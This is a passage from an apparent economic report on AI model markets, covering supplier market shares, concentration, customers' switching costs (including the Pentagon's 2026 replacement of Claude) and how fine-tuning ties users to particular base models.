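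Anthropic's lead may also be shrinking. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the quarter, while its consumer revenue grew by 20 per cent. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery to newer models and business products, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) adds "aggressive price cuts". Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already gaining in Ramp's data in August. In early September, spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. The recovery was expensive, with OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter rising from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

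### Consumers, defaults and bundles

OpenAI's position among consumers is much stronger. ChatGPT had more than a billion users in June 2026, though the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower put its share of assistant users at 46.4 per cent, below half for the first time. Its share has been falling because the market is growing faster than ChatGPT is. By October OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, the vast majority of them on the free version, after adding about 200 million free users and 22 million paying ones in the third quarter.

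Cohen and colleagues' estimate of around 79 per cent is so much higher that the two estimates probably measure different things. Counting users gives somebody who found an assistant on a new phone and tried it once the same weight as a regular user, while counting visits or time spent gives the regular user more.

Google can put Gemini in front of people who never went looking for an assistant. It builds Gemini into Android phones and its search page, which economists call default placement. Since January 2025 it has also included Gemini in its standard business subscriptions, which they call bundling. Both practices let customers use Gemini with almost no effort, while they still have to choose a rival's product and often pay separately for it. In September 2025 the American judge Amit Mehta, ruling on remedies in the government's case against Google over internet search, barred exclusive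 contracts for distributing the Gemini app but allowed Google to keep paying for placement.

Microsoft has the same kind of advantage in offices. Among the large firms that Wang and colleagues surveyed, its 365 Copilot was the leading chat assistant and its GitHub Copilot the leading coding tool. Sixty-five per cent of the firms preferred to buy from an established software supplier, because they trusted the supplier, its product fitted their existing systems and buying was simpler.

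Wang and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which developers' willingness to recommend Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they had tried Cursor. Their satisfaction had depended partly on not knowing the alternative. That is close to entrenchment in the strict sense, rather than simply being well served. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in Cursor's maker, so it had a reason to publish this result.

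Bundling protects some products far better than others. According to Menlo's 2026 figures, established software companies receive 91 per cent of AI spending in IT departments and 68 per cent in human resources, where the AI is built into systems that firms already run. In coding they receive 4 per cent. Businesses spent $34 billion a year on AI coding tools, of which $24 billion went to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, up from about $1 billion the year before. Programmers can try a new tool in an afternoon, and GitHub Copilot's early start did not stop them from switching.

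This may be why Google's API share fell to 9 per cent even though Gemini was on so many screens. Developers who choose a model through an API aren't given a default. The figures also miss some business use of Google's AI, because Ramp doesn't record free tools or AI inside other software, and Menlo's 2025 totals left out AI features in existing products. The available measures therefore understate use of AI from the two companies that rely most on bundling.

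A bundle can also change which AI company gets the business without any choice by the user. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so its customers were indirectly OpenAI's customers for as long as Microsoft kept buying those models. In November 2026 Microsoft announced seven specialised models of its own along with a new version of Copilot. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, judged that Copilot was "beginning to block Claude in the enterprise". This is one newsletter's opinion within days of the launch, but the mechanism is plausible, because a supplier that owns the software can decide which models its customers see first.

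OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) argues that ChatGPT's consumer use drives business adoption, calling it a "powerful flywheel". This is partly right. OpenAI leads among large firms in general chat, searching company knowledge and customer support, which were among the first things businesses used AI for. But Anthropic, which has a tiny consumer following, overtook OpenAI in business spending through coding. Consumer familiarity seems to help mainly when people use AI for the same tasks at work as at home.

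### Whether OpenAI was displaced

The answer changes with the measure.

| Measure | OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses' API spending, September 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 31% | Behind Anthropic since mid-2025, but recovering |
| Spending by 100 large firms, January 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | about 56% | Still first, with a shrinking share |
| Businesses paying, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 40.6% | Overtaken by Anthropic; own rate flat |
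| Main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 33% | First, in a survey whose leader keeps changing |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 (孙) | $10 billion | Behind Anthropic, up nearly 50% in a quarter |
| Assistant users, June 2026 (Sensor Tower) | 46.4% | Below half for the first time; number of users rising |

OpenAI lost first place in business API spending, but its API business at least roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Menlo estimates that businesses spent $1.7 billion on generative AI of all kinds in 2023, so OpenAI's half of the API part was at most $0.85 billion. By 2025 the API market was worth $12.5 billion, and OpenAI's 27 per cent share came to about $3.4 billion.

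According to Menlo's 2024 report, as quoted by Willison, some businesses switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. Security and safety was the most common reason organisations gave for changing models (46 per cent), closely followed by price, performance and new capabilities. None of the sources shows how much of the money going to Anthropic came from customers switching from OpenAI and how much was new spending. New spending was probably the larger part, since at least 70 per cent of OpenAI's paying customers at Ramp were also paying Anthropic.

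Anthropic outgrew OpenAI among businesses, above all in coding, while OpenAI kept most of its customers and the larger consumer business. This is best described as OpenAI losing its lead among businesses, rather than the sudden loss of use that Claude 3.5 Sonnet suffered.

### How concentrated the market is

The best-known series on market concentration suggests that the leading companies are not secure even as a group. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for companies selling model use fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent within 18 months. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that the case for antitrust action has become less urgent.

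The market shares behind that series rest on weak evidence. Du assembled prices for 318 models, records of how developers trained some 3,200 models, and 62 historical price points, none of which show how much anyone bought. Du acknowledges using a proxy to estimate market shares because transaction data were unavailable, but doesn't describe the proxy, so readers can't check whether DeepSeek's 13 per cent is a share of customers, tokens or something else. Menlo's mid-2025 figure for DeepSeek's share of business use was 1 per cent.

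Du's description of the market as "moderately concentrated" is questionable too. Du uses the term because the index has dropped below 2,500, but the merger guidelines that the American competition authorities issued in December 2023 classify a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, and the index is at 2,086.

Applying the same formula to Menlo's market-share estimates gives a different history. The estimates omit some small suppliers, so the index can only be given as a range. The lower figure ignores the unlisted share, and the upper figure treats it as belonging to a single company.

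| | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index from Menlo's shares | 2,131–2,300 | 2,770–2,914 | 4,067–4,092 |

On these figures, concentration nearly doubled in little more than a year and approached the level Du gives for early 2023, with Anthropic leading instead of OpenAI. The Andreessen Horowitz survey also implies a highly concentrated market, since OpenAI's 56 per cent share contributes 3,136 points by itself. The two investors disagree about who leads, but both show one company taking more than half of the money.

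Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also increased their combined share of what businesses spent on using AI, from 50 per cent in 2025 to 69 per cent in 2026. A partner at Menlo told 岳 that the difficulty of building frontier models gives the leading companies a huge advantage, though no single company's lead is permanent.

Outside that group, positions are much less stable. In late 2025 Meta's Llama was still the open-weight model that American businesses used most, and Chinese models made up only about a tenth of those businesses' open-weight use. By September 2026 Chinese models accounted for 89 per cent of business spending on open-weight models. Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot, had 61 per cent and Llama had 7. The earlier figures measure use and the later ones measure spending, but that difference can't plausibly explain so large a reversal.

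Open-weight models also have a larger share of use than of spending. Their share of American businesses' tokens rose from 11 to 19 per cent in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. The difference is due to price. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models, so 19 per cent of the tokens brings in only about 4 per cent of the money. The leading companies' share of revenue therefore depends on customers continuing to pay about five times as much per token for closed models, even as they give a growing share of their work to open ones.

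## What it costs a customer to switch

Most customers who change models stay with the same supplier, even though open-weight models cost about a fifth as much per token as closed ones. One possible reason is that leaving would cost them more than it saves. Economists call this expense a switching cost. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economic research, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain that buyers face a switching cost when they have made an investment that only works with their current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. The investment can be equipment, training or the effort of setting up a relationship.

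It is hard to tell from usage data whether customers stay with a product because of switching costs, habit or a real preference, as with the programmers who stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Farrell and Klemperer mention a study of breakfast cereal in which households behaved as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Changing cereals requires no migration, so the estimate must mostly reflect habit and taste.

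### Low prices first, higher prices later

The standard model has one customer, two identical sellers and two periods. Serving the customer costs a seller c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing sellers costs the customer s. In the first period, neither seller can commit to a price for the second.

In the second period, the rival can't charge less than c₂ without making a loss, and the customer would also have to pay s to move. The current seller can therefore charge almost c₂ + s and keep the customer, for a profit of s. Both sellers foresee this profit in the first period, and each cuts its price to win it until nothing is left:

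first price = c₁ − s

second price = c₂ + s

The two prices add up to c₁ + c₂, the same total the customer would have paid with no switching cost. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. He thinks customers usually do worse than in this simple version, because in most models sellers focus on the customers they already have and compete less for each other's customers, which keeps prices up. He concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

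AI companies clearly offer bargains. They give away chat apps, let coding tools use new models free for a while, and run large losses. The higher prices that should follow are harder to find. Closed models mostly keep their launch price, and the average price Anthropic's customers paid per token halved in the autumn of 2026.

But a price can fall and still include a markup. Suppose a year's service costs the seller $10,000 in the first year and $2,000 in the second, and switching costs the customer $3,000. In the economic model, the seller charges $7,000 and then $5,000. The second-year price is lower, but it is still $3,000 more than the service costs to provide. The cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly, so we can't tell from prices alone whether AI companies are exploiting customers who find it hard to leave.

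### What an AI customer would have to redo

Changing models takes some work even when the customer stays with the same company, and changing companies adds more. Economists have mostly studied the work added by changing companies. Farrell and Klemperer discuss switching between one company's products in a footnote, using the example of IBM, whose computers were incompatible with one another until it introduced the System/360 family in the 1960s. Both kinds of work matter for AI customers because they change models so often.

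| What the customer has | Newer model, same company | Model from another company |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and test suites | Retest, rewrite a little | Retest, rewrite more |
| Tool connections and agent software | Mostly carry over | Reconnect and set permissions again |
| Stored embeddings | Keep, unless the embedding model changes | Keep, unless the embedding model changes |
| Chat history and memory | Stay in the account | Lost unless the user exports them |
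| Security approval | Usually a short review | Full review of a new supplier |
| Spending commitment | Still counts | May be wasted |

A prompt is the written instruction that a customer's software sends to the model. Teams refine their prompts around a particular model's mistakes, and they keep a test suite, a set of tasks with known good answers, to check that nothing has broken. Most of the tests carry over to a new model, but the prompts may need rewriting. Users also have to adjust. Every model fails in its own ways, as Scientific American points out, and users spend months learning them. A successor from the same company probably fails in more familiar ways than a rival's model does.

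**Tools and agents.** An agent has to be set up with access to a customer's files, databases and other software. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* counts this setup among the main things that protect the American AI companies, particularly where a customer has built Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex into the automated checks that run whenever a programmer changes the code. Claude Code users keep this setup when Anthropic releases a new Claude model, but have to redo it if they switch to Codex.

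**Embeddings** are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that software can find related documents. Numbers from two embedding models are not comparable, so a customer who changes embedding models must process the whole archive again. This is a fairly weak tie, because a small separate model usually produces the embeddings, and the customer can replace the model that writes the answers without redoing the archive. Redoing it is also cheap. When OpenAI launched its smaller embedding model in January 2024, it charged 2 cents per million tokens, or $20 for a billion. Checking that the search still finds the right documents probably costs more.

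Chat assistants store past conversations and notes about the user, and users keep both when the company changes the model. For individuals, losing them is probably the biggest practical drawback of leaving for another company, apart from any attachment to a particular model.

**Approval and contracts.** Banks, hospitals and governments review how a new supplier handles data before they use its products. Large customers also often commit to spending a minimum amount with a supplier or cloud company in return for a discount, and they lose money if they leave early. That loss is a transfer from buyer to seller, unlike the working time used up in rewriting prompts. A commitment to a cloud company such as Amazon ties the customer less closely to one AI company, because Amazon sells models from several.

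Customers who have fine-tuned a closed model lose that work too.

Farrell and Klemperer also separate learning costs from transactional costs. A customer incurs a learning cost once and can later return to the first seller without incurring it again, but incurs a transactional cost at every switch. Most of the costs of switching AI models are closer to learning costs. A team with working prompts for both Claude and GPT can move between them with little effort, at least until new versions make the prompts out of date.

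### When switching pays

A customer gains from switching when

monthly gain × months of expected advantage > switching cost

The gain from switching includes lower bills, better results and saved staff time. It lasts until the current supplier catches up, because after that the customer could have had the same benefits by staying.

Suppose switching to a rival costs $60,000 and the rival's model is worth $5,000 a month more to the customer. The switch pays for itself after 12 months. If the customer expects the rival's lead to last three months, switching gains $15,000 in value, for a net loss of $45,000, so the customer should stay with the worse model.

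Customers replace models much more readily than they change suppliers, partly because a successor from the same company is easier to adopt and its advantage lasts longer. An old model rarely catches up with its successor, while a rival's lead can disappear with the current supplier's next release.

How quickly a switch pays for itself also depends on how much the customer uses the model. A customer with ten times the use might gain $50,000 a month and recover the same $60,000 switching cost in about five weeks. Heavy users of a single application should therefore be among the first to leave. Large organisations are a different case because they have more software to convert and stricter approval rules.

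Frequent changes in which model leads can therefore protect an established supplier. If leads last two years, the customer in the example gains $120,000 from a move that costs $60,000, so it switches. If leads last three months, the gain doesn't cover the cost, and the customer stays. This protection depends on customers expecting the supplier to catch up, so it helps a company that regularly regains the lead but not one that has fallen behind for good.

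The advantage gained by switching models can be brief. When Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a widely used index of ability. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days later and moved to the top of the index. Anyone who had left Claude for better quality would have been behind within days. Customers who wanted lower bills had a better reason to move, since running the index's full set of tests cost 35 per cent less with Kimi K3 than with Opus 4.8, but they might have had to wait because Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and paused new subscriptions.

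Klemperer makes a similar argument about Microsoft. If everybody believes that Microsoft could win back any customers it lost, they may all rationally choose its products even if it never offers the best quality or a low price. His argument depends on network effects, meaning that software is worth more to each user when many others use it. AI customers have less reason to care what others use, so the expectation that a supplier will catch up matters to them mainly because of their own switching costs.

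This protection is weaker when the same rival usually holds the lead, because the gains from its short leads add up. Suppose the rival's model is worth $5,000 a month more than the incumbent's for nine months of every year and $5,000 a month less for the other three. Switching then gains the customer $30,000 a year and recovers the $60,000 switching cost in two years, although no single lead lasts long enough to recover it. Fast progress can also weaken the protection by making each lead more valuable. If the new model were worth $25,000 a month more, a three-month lead would be enough to cover the switching cost.

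### How a company can lose first place and keep every customer

Switching costs don't protect a supplier in the competition for new customers, who have nothing to move. In a growing market, new customers' choices can be enough to change which supplier leads.

Suppose one company has all 100 customers in a market. The market grows to 300, nobody leaves, and a rival wins 80 per cent of the 200 new customers. The rival now has 160 customers. The first company keeps its 100 and gains 40, for a total of 140, or about 47 per cent of the market. It is now in second place, even though it has 40 per cent more customers than before.

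In general, if the market grows to *m* times its original size and the rival wins a fraction *r* of the new customers, then

first company's share = [1 + (m − 1)(1 − r)] ÷ m

If *r* is the share of new customers the rival wins and *m* is the market's size as a multiple of its original size, the rival takes the lead once *m* exceeds 1 + 1 ÷ (2*r* − 1). The market has to grow to about 2.7 times its original size if the rival wins 80 per cent of new customers, and to six times if it wins 60 per cent. A rival that wins half or less never gets ahead unless some of the original customers leave.

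Switching costs may even help the rival. A company that charges everyone the same price has to choose between a high price, which earns more from existing customers, and a low price, which attracts new ones. The more customers it already has, the more it gains from the high price. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to shrink large market shares and enlarge small ones. The effect should be weaker for AI than in theory, because AI companies can charge different prices by negotiating discounts with large customers.

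OpenRouter's figures for 2026 closely resemble the example. Between January and late July, the share of its tokens processed by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 to 23 per cent. Use of these models almost tripled, but other models accounted for 83 per cent of the growth in total tokens.

These are net figures, so some customers may have left the four companies while others increased their use. Much of the growth may also come from cheap work that nobody would have paid a leading company to do.

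### How often customers change supplier

The most direct figures come from a summer 2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large companies (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Over the previous year, 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier, 23 per cent had not switched models, and 11 per cent had changed supplier. If 11 per cent changed supplier every year, about 30 per cent of a supplier's original customers would have left after three years.

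The survey also found that Anthropic's users moved quickly to its newer models. A month after Claude 4 Sonnet came out, 45 per cent of them were using it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share had fallen from 83 per cent to 16. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out in between, so some of that fall probably happened before Claude 4 Sonnet's release.

Menlo describes changing supplier as "relatively easy, but increasingly rare". If switching is easy, the 11 per cent mostly reflects satisfied customers rather than high switching costs. The split doesn't show whether this is so, because it doesn't record how many customers turned down a better offer. It also leaves out customer size, and probably doesn't count customers who added a second supplier while keeping the first. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if customers appear loyal. The figure is more than a year old. It predates the widespread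 use of coding agents, which have made switching harder, and the rapid growth of cheap Chinese models, which has increased the benefit of switching.

Businesses' spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in roughly the six months before the survey, so new spending made up 58 per cent of the total. With growth that fast, market shares could change a great deal even if only one team in nine switched supplier.

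Wang and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that switching costs were rising, which strengthens suppliers that won large firms early. They cited as evidence that many of OpenAI's customers still used older models, often because these "work well enough". Seventy-five per cent of Anthropic's customers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, while 46 per cent of OpenAI's ran GPT-5.2 or its Pro version.

This is weak support for the claim. Anthropic's customers had had longer to upgrade, because Sonnet 4.5 had been available since September and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 only in December. Keeping an old OpenAI model when a newer one is available also doesn't show that leaving OpenAI is expensive, since those customers may gain little from the new model. The survey also found evidence against the claim. Eighty-one per cent of the firms were using or testing three or more families of models, up from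 68 per cent less than a year earlier, and a firm that already has a second supplier can usually move work to it more cheaply.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, published in October 2026, infers switching costs from the premium that OpenRouter's customers pay for closed models. It cites an estimate that moving work to open models could save the world economy about $25 billion a year, and concludes that customers were paying for reliability and integration, and to avoid migration costs. But OpenRouter's customers can switch very easily, so migration costs probably explain less of the premium there than almost anywhere else.

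The paper's comparison of share prices is more informative. In the days around Kimi K3's release, shares in the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35 per cent and 17 per cent respectively, while futures tied to the value of OpenAI fell by 5 per cent and those tied to Anthropic by 2 per cent. Investors seem to have thought that the new frontier model threatened other Chinese developers far more than the American leaders, which have large customer bases, their own agent software and established contracts. But the futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, possibly in small volumes, and other news also moved the markets then.

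Some customers do leave when the saving is large enough. Lindy, an AI startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. If the saving was $3 million a year, a $60,000 migration would have paid for itself in about a week, and a $1 million migration in four months. A large price difference may also outlast a lead in quality, because the more expensive company has to cut its prices, not just release a better model.

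### The Pentagon's move away from Claude

In 2026 the American government forced the Pentagon, one of Anthropic's most prominent customers, to leave. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. The company refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump announced that the government would stop doing business with Anthropic, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out its products (Fortune, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, which extended the ban to military contractors.

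People who worked with the systems expected replacing Claude to be slow and expensive, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of the software. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to doing such work by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

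Some staff deliberately delayed leaving Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. This was sensible for anyone who expected a short ban, since an agency that switched at once might have paid to leave Claude and then again to return.

On 10 September, about a week after the six months ran out, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Anthropic. He said that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 25 September, Reuters reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the ban (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Palantir's chief technology officer,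 Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. The Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

The migration took about seven months, slightly longer than the order allowed and much less than Saunders had feared. Security approval can evidently go faster when leadership wants it to. None of these reports gives the cost, and the claim that operations were unaffected comes from a company whose product depended on the change going well. That claim also seems to conflict with the accounts from March of staff falling back on Excel, though that disruption may have been temporary.

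Opinions differ on whether users ended up with something worse. In March one contractor called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael was defending his own department's decision, but OpenAI and xAI had also released better models since March. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official said this was because those systems lacked API access and agents, not because the replacement models were worse.

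The case puts a rough limit on how long switching costs can delay a customer that has to leave, even one with classified networks and software built around a single model. It doesn't show how often customers leave by choice, because the president ordered this change. Switching is easier for customers who must leave a *model* but not a company, and few of them change supplier when they do, as the replacements for shut-down models on GitHub showed.

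### What makes switching cheaper

Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. Many businesses have reached the same conclusion. Some use routing services such as OpenRouter. Wang and colleagues found that large firms were moving from fine-tuning to sending different tasks to different models.

Routing removes the technical work of switching, but the firm still has to test the new model. A firm that keeps its prompts and tests up to date for several suppliers pays part of the switching cost in advance, as a running expense. If this cuts the cost of the next switch from $60,000 to $10,000, a gain of $5,000 a month recovers that cost in two months instead of twelve. Switching is then worthwhile even if the new model leads for only three months, so fast turnover no longer protects the established supplier.

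A routing platform can itself become hard to leave. Sankar said the ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. The Pentagon can now replace an AI company more easily than before, but it does so through Palantir's software.

Shared standards reduce the programming needed to connect tools to a new model. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to data and other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A developer can write a connection once and use it with any of the three companies' models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* nevertheless lists the protocol's setup among the switching costs, because a customer who moves may have to configure passwords and access rules again.

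Individuals can take some of their history with them. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and Anthropic lets new users import memories by asking their old assistant to list what it has stored about them and pasting the answer into Claude. This transfers facts and stated preferences well enough, but it doesn't make the new assistant respond the way the old one did.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can also obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form. This covers what they typed, but regulators' guidance excludes conclusions the company has drawn from it, so an assistant's own notes about a user may not be covered. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud services and probably hosted AI models. It limits the notice period for leaving to two months, requires suppliers to help with the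 transfer and, from January 2027, bans switching charges.

The Data Act does not prohibit penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so spending commitments can still discourage a customer from switching. It also does not reduce the work of rewriting prompts and testing them on a new model, which is probably the largest expense of switching for many businesses. Coding agents may lower that expense, since they can already do much of the rewriting and run the tests.

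## Whether fine-tuning ties users to an older model

Most of what a customer builds around a model, such as tests and tool connections, still works with the same company's next version, but fine-tuning usually doesn't carry over. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a narrower task or style. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its past discharge letters, for example, so that the model writes new ones in the same format. The changes made by this training fit only the base model it started from. Fine-tuning could therefore keep customers on an old model even when they don't want to switch companies.

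### What fine-tuning changes

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers and adjusts every number slightly, which produces a new model as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original matrix W as it is and trains a small correction to add to it:

W becomes W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but together they contain only 131,072 numbers, 0.78 per cent as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for this count, which is the rank times the sum of the number of inputs and the number of outputs. A lower rank means the correction contains fewer numbers, but it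 also limits what the correction can change.

*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that the method cut the number of trained values in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on the four models tested. The correction, called an adapter, is small enough that one copy of a base model can serve many customers, each with their own adapter.

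An adapter corrects a particular model's weights, so it depends on their original values. If a weight in the old model is 2 and the task needs 3, training adds 1. If the same weight in the new model is 2.1, adding 1 gives 3.1, which is probably close enough. If the new weight is −1, the result is 0, and the correction may do more harm than good. Two models that behave alike can still have very different weights, because a network works equally well with its internal units in another order. Often the adapter doesn't have the right shape for the new model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B passes 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, while Qwen2.5-7B passes 3,584.

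### Carrying the work over to a new model

The obvious way to move to a newer model is to keep the training examples and train again. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tuned Llama 3.0 8B for Malagasy with 14,600 examples and four graphics processors. Computing power is hardly an obstacle for a model of that size. Checking the new version takes more of a customer's time, and some customers no longer have the examples.

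A customer without the fine-tuning examples can ask the old tuned model a large set of questions and train the new model on its answers. The new model then also learns the old one's mistakes. With a closed model, the customer has to collect the answers before the company shuts the old version down.

Lin and colleagues tested a cheaper method that needs no training. They subtracted the old base model's weights from those of its tuned version and added the difference to the new base model:

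new tuned model ≈ new base + (old tuned model − old base)

They first tried this with Meta's general instruction training for its Llama models. The table shows percentage scores for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

| | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0, tuned by Meta | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
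| Llama 3.1, untuned | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 plus the 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned by Meta | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

The transfer turned a model that rarely followed instructions into one that usually did. On other tasks, though, the new model was about as good as the old tuned one, and it was far behind Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 in competition maths. A customer who updates this way keeps the earlier investment in fine-tuning but may gain little from the new model. Lin and colleagues also emphasise that the transferred model beat Meta's on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but a 1.3-point difference on a few hundred questions could easily be chance.

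Their experiment with languages is closer to what a customer would do. They tuned Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.0 separately for three languages and added each resulting change in weights to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. On a general-knowledge test in Turkish, this raised Llama 3.1's score from 27.7 to 43.2 per cent, the same score as the tuned Llama 3.0. In Malagasy, the score rose from 27.6 to 32.3. In Sinhala, it fell slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the tuned Llama 3.0 (29.0). The experiment did not test how Llama 3.1 would have scored after direct training on the same examples, which would have been the most useful comparison.

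Transfer fails when the two models are too far apart. Lin and colleagues tested the limit using five snapshots of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, taken at different points in its original training and treated as successive versions. They tuned each snapshot on the same maths problems and added the resulting weight differences to the other snapshots. Moving the difference from the fourth snapshot to the fifth raised the GSM8K score from 65.5 to 77.1 per cent, slightly better than tuning the fifth directly (75.5). Moving the difference from the first snapshot to the fifth cut the score to 19.6. Most failures occurred in transfers between the first three snapshots and the last two, which came from a later stage of training on more specialised text.

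Even a bad transfer can be a useful starting point. When Lin and colleagues trained the damaged model further, it reached 78.6 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent from tuning the fifth snapshot alone. Some of that gain may come from more total training, since the first snapshot had already been trained on the same problems.

These methods help some users more than others. Training examples can be reused with any model that allows fine-tuning, including a competitor's. Adding weight differences works only between closely related models whose weights have the same shape, so it lowers the cost of moving from one Llama model to the next but not of switching from Llama to Qwen. Most customers of closed models can't use this method because they don't have access to the weights.

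### Llama's lost lead

Individual adapters may be cheap to replace, but a popular base model also has an ecosystem of derivatives, tools, tutorials and hosting services that other people have built around it. Developers who pick it find ready-made adapters and answers to common problems, which should attract more developers. If ecosystems entrench a model, Meta's Llama should have been very hard to displace in 2024.

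Most public derivatives are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used its records of 1.86 million models to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct derivatives, five were fine-tuned versions and the other 13 were quantised, meaning that their weights were stored less precisely so that they would run on cheaper hardware. The ten largest families all grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off.

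The most common base for new derivatives has changed twice since late 2023. According to *The ATOM Report*, models from the French company Mistral were the base for 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and fell to 11 per cent by February 2026. By then, Alibaba's Qwen had reached 69 per cent, up from 1 per cent in January 2024.

Llama 4's poor reception can't fully explain Qwen's rise, which began with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, seven months before Llama 4 came out. Llama was then near the height of its popularity and had the larger ecosystem. Qwen offered more model sizes and frequent updates, and its small models were especially popular. People who fine-tune at home or on a small budget need small models, so offering them probably mattered more than having the best large one.

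Developers kept building on Llama after Qwen overtook it. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counted over 113,000 models built on Qwen and 27,000 built on Llama. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 for Qwen, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. If the two counts follow the same rules, people added about 38,000 Qwen derivatives and 5,000 Llama derivatives between the two reports, so Llama's collection was still growing, but most new projects started elsewhere.

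Derivative counts are therefore good evidence about newcomers, but they don't show whether anybody who had tuned Llama replaced it with Qwen. They also leave out private models, which presumably account for most business fine-tuning. Businesses seem to have moved later than hobbyists. Qwen was the base for at least 40 per cent of new derivatives from May 2025, while Llama kept its lead among American businesses until late that year and had lost it by September 2026. The delay, which lasted months rather than years, could reflect private fine-tuning or just slower decisions by businesses.

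### Why downloads of old models mislead

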